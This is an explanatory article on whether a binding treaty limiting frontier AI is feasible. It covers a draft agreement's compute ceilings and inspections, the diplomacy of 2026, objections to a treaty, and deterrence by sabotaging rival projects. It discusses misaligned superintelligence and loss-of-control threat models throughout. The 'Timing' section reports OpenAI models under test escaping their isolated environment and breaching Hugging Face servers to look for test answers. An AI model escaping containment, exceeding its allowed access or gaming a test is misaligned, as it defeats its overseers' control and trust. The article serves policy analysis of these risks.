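# Whether a binding treaty on frontier AI is feasible

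## What a binding treaty would require, and the case for one

A binding treaty on frontier AI would legally oblige states to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty existed in December 2026. Researchers have drafted one in detail, and campaigners in several countries want governments to negotiate one, but governments have so far kept to declarations and talks.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Developers train these systems by using software to adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well on very large amounts of data. The first long training run is called pre-training, and any later run that adjusts the same model is called post-training. Running a finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Training and inference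 both take compute, the computing power that people count in chips or arithmetic operations. The unit for operations is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. The common yardstick for chips is the H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second.

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies aim to build it. Supporters of a treaty fear that a superintelligence with goals other than those its makers intended (a "misaligned" one) could cause a permanent loss of control, leaving people unable to direct or stop it.

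### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Its aim is a moratorium that would last, potentially for decades, until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe to build. The drafters describe most of the numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

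Any state could join, but the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit others. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits, and either council member could veto its actions. The institute's researchers also wrote a more conventional version for the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of their colleagues. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an international agency with a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would decide most votes by simple majority. Both versions set the same limits on training.

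| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned |
| From 10^22 FLOP up to those ceilings | Allowed only with advance reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The ceiling is below the amount of compute companies had already used to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were over the ceiling in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many are freely available to download online, but a separate cap on post-training would keep anyone from improving them much. For runs in the monitored band, a developer would hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese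 inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

A limit on training operations can be enforced only if someone knows where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every state would have to move each cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Under realistic but favourable assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Someone cheating with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, but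 would need two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, mostly inference on existing models. Inspectors would monitor that use with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and would rerun declared work to verify the declarations. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. New chips would be tracked from the factory onwards, which is easier because a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. To give states a reason to join, the agreement would normally prevent non-members from buying chips or the equipment to make them.

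The most unusual part of the draft is its restriction of research. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22, the level that nobody monitors, in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training methods that spread a run across many small sites, and on faster AI chips and better ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, stays legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters put the technical staff of the top AI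 companies at around 5,000 people, a number that intelligence services could plausibly keep track of. Scher (2025) called the policing of research one of the plan's weak points when he presented an earlier version of the text in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

For suspicious sites outside the declared system there are challenge inspections, which the drafters modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would face more than 20 such visits a year. Here the choice between the two versions of the council matters a good deal. Under the fifteen-member version a majority can order an inspection. Under the two-power version the council must agree unanimously, so that either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The drafters' compensation for this is that both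 powers run independent verification with their own intelligence services and receive everything the Technical Body collects. (Whether any of this would catch a determined cheat is a separate dispute.)

Enforcement starts with a written complaint. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. After that, the council can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come before anything harsher. The last step is sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, or military strikes on data centres, which the draft calls "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence could take such action against members or non-members. It would have to publish its purpose and the conditions on which it would stop, and the other members would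 promise not to retaliate. A state can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large clusters in that time and remains a possible target afterwards.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once, so they sketch one possible path in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration by their leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, make confidential yearly disclosures about powerful systems and give advance notice of large training runs. Negotiating actual limits and testing ways to verify them would wait until the third stage, and the agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence with safeguards in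 place.

### The advocates' argument

The case for such a drastic treaty starts from the claim that an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten its makers' own country as much as any other, no matter who built it or where. How likely this is remains in dispute. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. They argue that even the moderate estimates would justify a halt, because regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

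No state can bring about that halt alone. The drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that bound only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years, until the next country reached the same point. Each developer can believe the race is dangerous and still see no use in dropping out. This is a typical collective action problem, and such problems are the usual reason for a treaty.

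Advocates also want the halt early, because nobody knows how much further development is safe. Scher compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. Delay could also make the treaty harder to enforce. The draft assumes that existing models are harmless enough for people to keep running them, but that assumption dates from August 2025, and models have advanced a good deal since. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, a ban on training is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to police what people do with finished models, which the drafters expect to be harder and perhaps impossible.

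A binding treaty also has precedents. Although the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, they capped the size of their underground nuclear tests in 1974, abolished most of their intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty, and agreed in the 1991 START treaty to cuts that removed thousands of warheads. Verifying START involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. In 1922, the naval powers agreed to warship limits that forced them to scrap ships they already had. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would similarly fall below the existing frontier.

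How far do these cases carry? Scher offers them only as evidence that such arrangements are possible, and he lists the differences himself. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. The same AI that is dangerous is also useful, and most people do not yet regard it as they regard nerve gas. The money is on another scale too: he set a market of about $10 billion for the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned against Nvidia's $4 trillion value on the stock market. (Yearly sales and the value of a company are different measures, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is plainly large.)

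One difference, in his view, favours a treaty: a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. The case for a treaty depends largely on whether leaders believe this. If they did, they would have nothing to gain by racing and would need a treaty mainly for reassurance about rivals who might be less wise. Leaders who thought they could probably keep control would expect to gain more from superintelligence than states gave up in any past arms control agreement, and would have a correspondingly strong reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to defect illusory, but they concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They also acknowledge that the world would forgo benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might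 leak secrets, and governments would gain surveillance powers that they could abuse.

### Who is calling for limits

The broadest public appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public firmly supports it. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the starkest version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is another prominent advocate. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, calls for governments to act before "another warning shot".

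*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban the technology. The MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

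These people agree more about the danger than about how to address it. Signing the 2025 statement did not mean endorsing a limit of 16 chips or air strikes on data centres. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, proposes measures that each country could enforce by itself. In September 2026 its president, Anthony Aguirre, called for licensing, legal liability for companies and executives, the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

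### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

A treaty like the one the institute drafted needs the United States and China, and the two governments talked in 2026. In May President Trump said that he and President Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and Salvador welcomed the remark as a major step (*President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and Axios also reported a bilateral dialogue (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump played the deal down within a week, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

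The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. An incident channel resembles the secure communications in the second of the institute's six stages, but limits on training belong to the third.

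Other governments have gone further in their public statements. At the UN General Assembly in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. According to Aguirre, Trump used the same meeting to reject any international scheme to govern AI. On November 30 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the announcement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, all of which have yet to be negotiated. China has been building its own institutions. In July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial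 Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

The American arrangement that sounds most like a commitment is domestic. On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord that he called "morally binding". The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. These steps are voluntary, though the signers left open making them law, NPR reported. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Neither this accord nor the talks with China has produced a legal ceiling on training or a right for one state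 to inspect another's data centres, and the British proposal has not been adopted.

Critics of a binding treaty argue that states could not enforce it, that it comes too early, that it would restrain only the honest, or that it would protect the companies and countries already ahead. Supporters of deterrence propose that states hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

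## Objections that a treaty is one-sided, too early or good for incumbents

### One-sided compliance

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign a treaty, cheat on it and use the time to catch up. They say American companies would more or less comply because American law enforces treaties at home, while the Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind in both leading models and the hardware to run them, a rule that slowed everyone else would narrow the gap. On this view, Chinese calls for international rules are not a sign of caution.

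Dodge and Hochberg cite as a precedent Germany's breach of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about but lacked the political will to respond to. Dodge and Hochberg also rate Soviet compliance as extremely poor. They add that a state that keeps a treaty learns less about the banned weapons than one that continues to build them. They put the likelihood that any treaty would limit the most advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

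In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, the physicist Steven Koonin reaches much the same conclusion without assuming bad faith. He argues that states comply with agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice, and otherwise defect. His main example is climate policy. Cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on identifiable groups, while the benefits are distant and shared with free riders, and the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements fell far short of their ambitions. He expects AI to be harder still, because a state that holds back gives up military power as well as money, and the temptation to defect would grow as AI became more decisive in war. He also argues that outsiders could see whether a democracy with open research was complying, while compliance would in practice be optional for an authoritarian state.

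The climate record, however, does not show a clear split between democracies that comply and autocracies that cheat. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had filed their national plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due. Only the United States has used the agreement's withdrawal clause, and it has done so twice. It also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. American law may hold companies to a treaty while the United States remains a party, but it does not stop a president from withdrawing, so Chinese negotiators have reason to worry that one would.

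Arms control has a mixed record too. CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, points out that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has held, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. This roughly fits Koonin's rule if states had less use for the lasers than for submarines and bombing.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people. They cite estimates that these chokepoints will last five to ten years. But their own evidence shows that the existing controls leak badly. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. Such leaks weaken a policy of denial as much as they would weaken a treaty. The two policies are also compatible, since the institute's draft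 would deny chips to states that did not join.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also starts from the fact that China is behind, and draws the opposite conclusion. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic weapons, but he argues that China needs to talk now because its weakness exposes it to an American first move. That move might be a cyberattack using a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious flaws in major operating systems in the spring of 2026. He fears that without an agreement Xi might act first and take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it TSMC. He also thinks the United States cannot sustain an open-ended race, because it spends more on interest than on defence and has run down its munitions in a war with Iran. Ferguson therefore wants a détente based on AI arms control. His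 argument explains why China might sign, but it is weaker on why China would keep to the terms once it had caught up.

Do Chinese leaders fear a loss of control at all? The signals in 2026 were mixed. In September China rebuffed American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering", as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) recorded, yet The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers preparing for some of the same risks. A Chinese government safety framework warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

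The clearest statement came on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival, according to the essay. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

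Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* is poor evidence that the Chinese government would accept a ceiling on training, though it is a good indication of what the Party is willing to have its own members read. The essay does not ask for a ceiling. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leaving industry room to experiment. It also attacks export controls. A government that planned to cheat could publish the same warning, and Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" is weak evidence for the same reason. Acts that are hard to fake, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, would give each side much better evidence of the other's intentions.

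Treaty designers can also take account of how China is governed. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for a 20-year moratorium, relies on national regulators being adequately independent of politics, which Chinese regulators often are not. China's civil nuclear industry is a more realistic model. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work there alongside Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries, and the system relies on technical competence and outside checks. Local officials are a separate problem because they have a reason to protect a successful laboratory, which brings them growth and prestige. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspection teams. An AI treaty would likewise need inspectors who could bypass local authorities. These measures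 would help against evasion by companies or provinces, but not against cheating by the central government.

### Timing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared regulating superintelligence today with regulating jet engines decades before anyone had built one. Nobody can make a machine safe, or write sensible limits for it, without knowing how it will work. Jet travel became safe because engineers built engines, saw them fail and improved them. The worry is reasonable, because the draft agreement sets a provisional ceiling that better algorithms would soon erode.

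LeCun also thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are largely projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, quotes him on this but sides with those who consider the risk real. The occasion was an incident that month. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model when they broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in search of material about the test. Zhong Yan compares them to an exam candidate who leaves the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Neither model was a superintelligence, but the incident makes it harder to maintain that there is nothing yet to regulate. (Zhong Yan's remedy is faster governance.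 The commentary rejects any refusal to develop AI.)

Advocates of a treaty have a more basic reply to LeCun: limits have to come before the danger is plain, because there might be no second attempt after a permanent loss of control. Plane crashes are different because the engineers are still alive to find out what went wrong. A ceiling set too early would delay progress by some years, but one set too late may be useless. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the disaster is, and LeCun thinks it so unlikely that the delay would achieve almost nothing.

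The timing of a treaty may depend on politics anyway. The British think tank Chatham House expects that durable rules may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. If the advocates are right about the danger, waiting for a crisis is risky because the crisis could be too severe to survive.

Koonin doubts that a halt could last even if governments agreed to one. A state that gave up nuclear weapons lost a means of mass destruction, whereas one that stopped developing AI would forgo better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and compounding economic growth. Oncologists, farmers, software developers and eventually every patient would have something to lose. He argues that no administration could resist them indefinitely, whatever it had signed, and calls sustained restraint "probably unsustainable".

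The draft leaves existing models in use and allows research on particular applications, so a good part of what Koonin lists would continue. People would lose the further gains from stronger general-purpose models, but those are harder to miss because people have never had them. Public opinion is also less friendly to AI than Koonin's argument suggests. Ferguson cites polls in which 76 percent of Americans want AI regulated and two-thirds of those aged 18 to 29 would prefer a slower pace, and he reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects in 2025. Koonin answers that the hostility is overwhelmingly towards the way people use AI and the energy it consumes, and that few of the critics want their country to leave the frontier. The wish for a slower pace does not quite fit that description. Still, people would find it harder to support a slowdown for decades,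 while a relative waits for a drug, than to support one in a poll.

A halt would be easier to accept if governments knew how it would end. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental regimes, including the START treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol with its parent convention, and found no criteria in any of them for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early. START, for example, ran for 15 years with an option to extend, and let either party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

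For AI, Finke looks for a condition that would trigger a higher ceiling. Ideally it would track the real level of risk, leave little room for argument about whether it had been met, let states keep some freedom of action, and have worked in an earlier treaty. No candidate does all of this. A fixed expiry date is unambiguous but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the risk much better, but experts do not agree on how to measure that progress. The absence of AI accidents during the halt would be little evidence about the stronger systems that would follow, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

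Finke therefore recommends putting the limits in place first and settling the exit conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for raising the ceiling, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if an outsider began building one. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

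This partly answers Koonin, because a government can defend five years of restraint more easily than an open-ended halt. But companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last year preparing to speed up development, as Finke acknowledges. A state that wanted the race to resume would only have to refuse every proposed condition and wait. The institute's draft carries the opposite risk, since its halt could last for decades.

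### Leading companies

A ceiling on training could protect the companies that reached the frontier before it took effect. A large company can afford to apply for permits and open its training code to inspectors, but a small one may not be able to. Nobody could train a new model above the ceiling to rival the existing ones. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but does not want them to become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. In the Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk*, a columnist writes that when Americans talk about "existential risks" from frontier models, the technology giants appear both as the source of the danger and as essential partners in controlling it.

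Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to more than 50 large organisations before any public release, but not to OpenAI, its main rival. Ferguson raises the suspicion that this is a cartel. His own plan is open to the same objection, because he wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, which would let them choose who gets the best systems.

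The suspicion reached an American court in September 2026. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors that would leave customers with less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White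 House for regulation. Their complaint therefore targets private coordination, and if anything it strengthens the case for public rules. Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks among the companies.

A low ceiling would also affect the largest developers first, because they would have to stop the work on which their growth depends, while a start-up that trains only small models would face no paperwork. Not all companies act as if strict rules would benefit them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz support a political action committee that says AI rules would "stifle innovation", and Ferguson reports that it raised more than $125 million in a year. Incumbents would still have an advantage from their old models, although the cap on post-training would limit it. Negotiators could remove that advantage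 by also restricting the use of those models, but this would take away services that people already rely on.

### Leading states and the terms of a bargain

States usually compare a frontier AI treaty to the treaties on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. In 2017, countries without nuclear weapons produced a treaty to ban them altogether, which 95 states have signed, none of them a nuclear power.

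Ferguson would welcome a similar division for AI. He proposes that the United States and China use their "duopoly" to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. They would have to act quickly, since Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months of its appearance in April 2026. The institute's draft is open to the same objection, because its council would start with only those two members. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the venture capital in the field, and complains that developing countries have little say in the rules. The essay also condemns "club"-style groups that bypass the United Nations, though a two-power treaty would make China a member of such a group. Chatham House adds that many poorer countries care more about access to AI than about strict governance.

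As with companies, the ceiling would at first restrain only the leaders. A country without a frontier laboratory would have nothing to shut down, but it would give up the chance to build one. Advocates hope to make up for that by giving members chips for permitted uses, access to the safest advanced models, or part of the profits from a joint project. But compensation that raises a country's technical ability also makes it better able to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg point to the precedent of Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

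The problem is worse between the United States and China, because each would measure its gains against the other's. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* illustrates this with Plan A, a scenario in which the two powers agree to slow down. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These terms are the most likely to attract the Chinese government, but they are also the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead, however, would look like containment to Beijing. The scenario's own estimates give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent.

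Both governments could still gain from a deal, even on unequal terms, if they believed that the race would probably end in loss of control. If they cared mainly about relative power, every concession to one would be a loss to the other, and better inspections would not help. Chatham House sees little scope for a deal at present because, in its view, the United States has no incentive to bind its industry through a treaty and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. Friedman suggests smaller trades that either side could reverse, such as notifications, crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities, and relief from export controls in return for specific steps. He regards an agreement on the scale of Plan A as a distant possibility at the end of that process.

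## Deterrence by threat of sabotage as an alternative

The smaller trades that Friedman suggests still need both governments to want a deal. Supporters of deterrence think the United States and China could hold each other back without one. Their main text is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

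Hendrycks and colleagues considered a moratorium and rejected it. In one common version, countries would stop once tests showed that a model had a hazardous ability, such as expert hacking. But militaries want those abilities, so Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rival powers would all stop. They call a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work. This is a fair objection to a voluntary pause, but it has less force against the institute's later draft, which includes inspectors and chip registers.

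### How the threat would work

The argument starts with a state that is falling behind its rival. If the rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too large for anyone to resist. If the rival loses control, the AI itself threatens everyone. The trailing state is in danger either way, so it has good reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Unlike the case for a treaty, this reasoning holds even if leaders fear only one another and not the AI.

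The danger would be greatest during an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A lead of a few months may matter little at the ordinary pace of research, but if research sped up many times over, it could produce a gap that the other side could never close.

A state worried about a rival's AI progress could respond in escalating steps, starting with espionage and moving to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Beyond that, the conflict could widen to include threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that it is already the default. Frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and most laboratories have poor security, so a state that seeks dominance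 should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Left to itself, such a standoff could easily go wrong. A government might mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, or a limited attack might grow into a war. The paper therefore recommends several stabilising measures:

- Rivals should make clear in advance which steps they would take and in what order.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
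- Inspections, eventually with the help of AI, should separate dangerous projects from those that merely serve consumers.
- States should not harden their AI projects against attack.

The last of these, though it looks perverse, has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences because a country that could shield itself might feel free to strike first. Similarly, an impregnable data centre would remove a rival's means of stopping the project, so the rival might attack while it still could.

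Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last forever. They hope states will eventually allow a slow recursion under joint supervision and share the benefits. Their strategy also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means strengthening a country's own AI industry and armed forces.

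Deterrence by sabotage is in tension with nonproliferation. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from non-state actors, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the work and sabotage it. A laboratory's security could be too weak for the first purpose or too strong for the second, and criminal hackers with better AI tools would narrow the range that satisfies both.

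### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, listed seven reasons why MAD has worked and argued that none clearly carries over to AI.

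| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A launch is unmistakable | No single step marks the danger |
| Visibility | The victim can see an attack coming | Rivals may hide projects or misjudge them |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods |
| Surviving means of response | Very likely | Unclear |
| Effective response | Very likely to cause devastation | Developers can rebuild and move the work |
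| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing on their own | An advanced AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, answered this and other criticisms that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They say the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would disable a project before it became dangerous, much as the United States has tried to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, a state would not need forces that could survive a first strike, and the threat could deter even if nobody could tell who had carried out the sabotage. The aim is also more modest, since MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until states could move to something easier to verify.

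This deals with the third and fourth rows of the table but not with the trigger, the visibility of the project or the chance that sabotage works, and pre-emption makes those three more important. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War: MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first the policy. A nuclear power can leave its rival's missiles alone as long as they stay in their silos, but under MAIM it would have to keep judging whether the rival's research had gone too far.

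### Red lines and visibility

A red line is an activity that a state says or implies will provoke a response. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone could draw one for AI. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing", so that China never saw a moment that clearly justified an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the paper does name a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Rivals could clarify their limits through regular talks, and if talks failed, a first small act of sabotage would make them clear.

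The power grid example also weakens their argument, because Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American nuclear doctrine as a reason for China to hesitate before launching a cyberattack on an American AI project. An attack on the grid also differs from automating research because it is a deliberate act that a government can decide not to commit. Companies automate research gradually as they hand more of their work to AI systems, and a company could pass the point that alarms Beijing without making any decision that looked like a bid for dominance.

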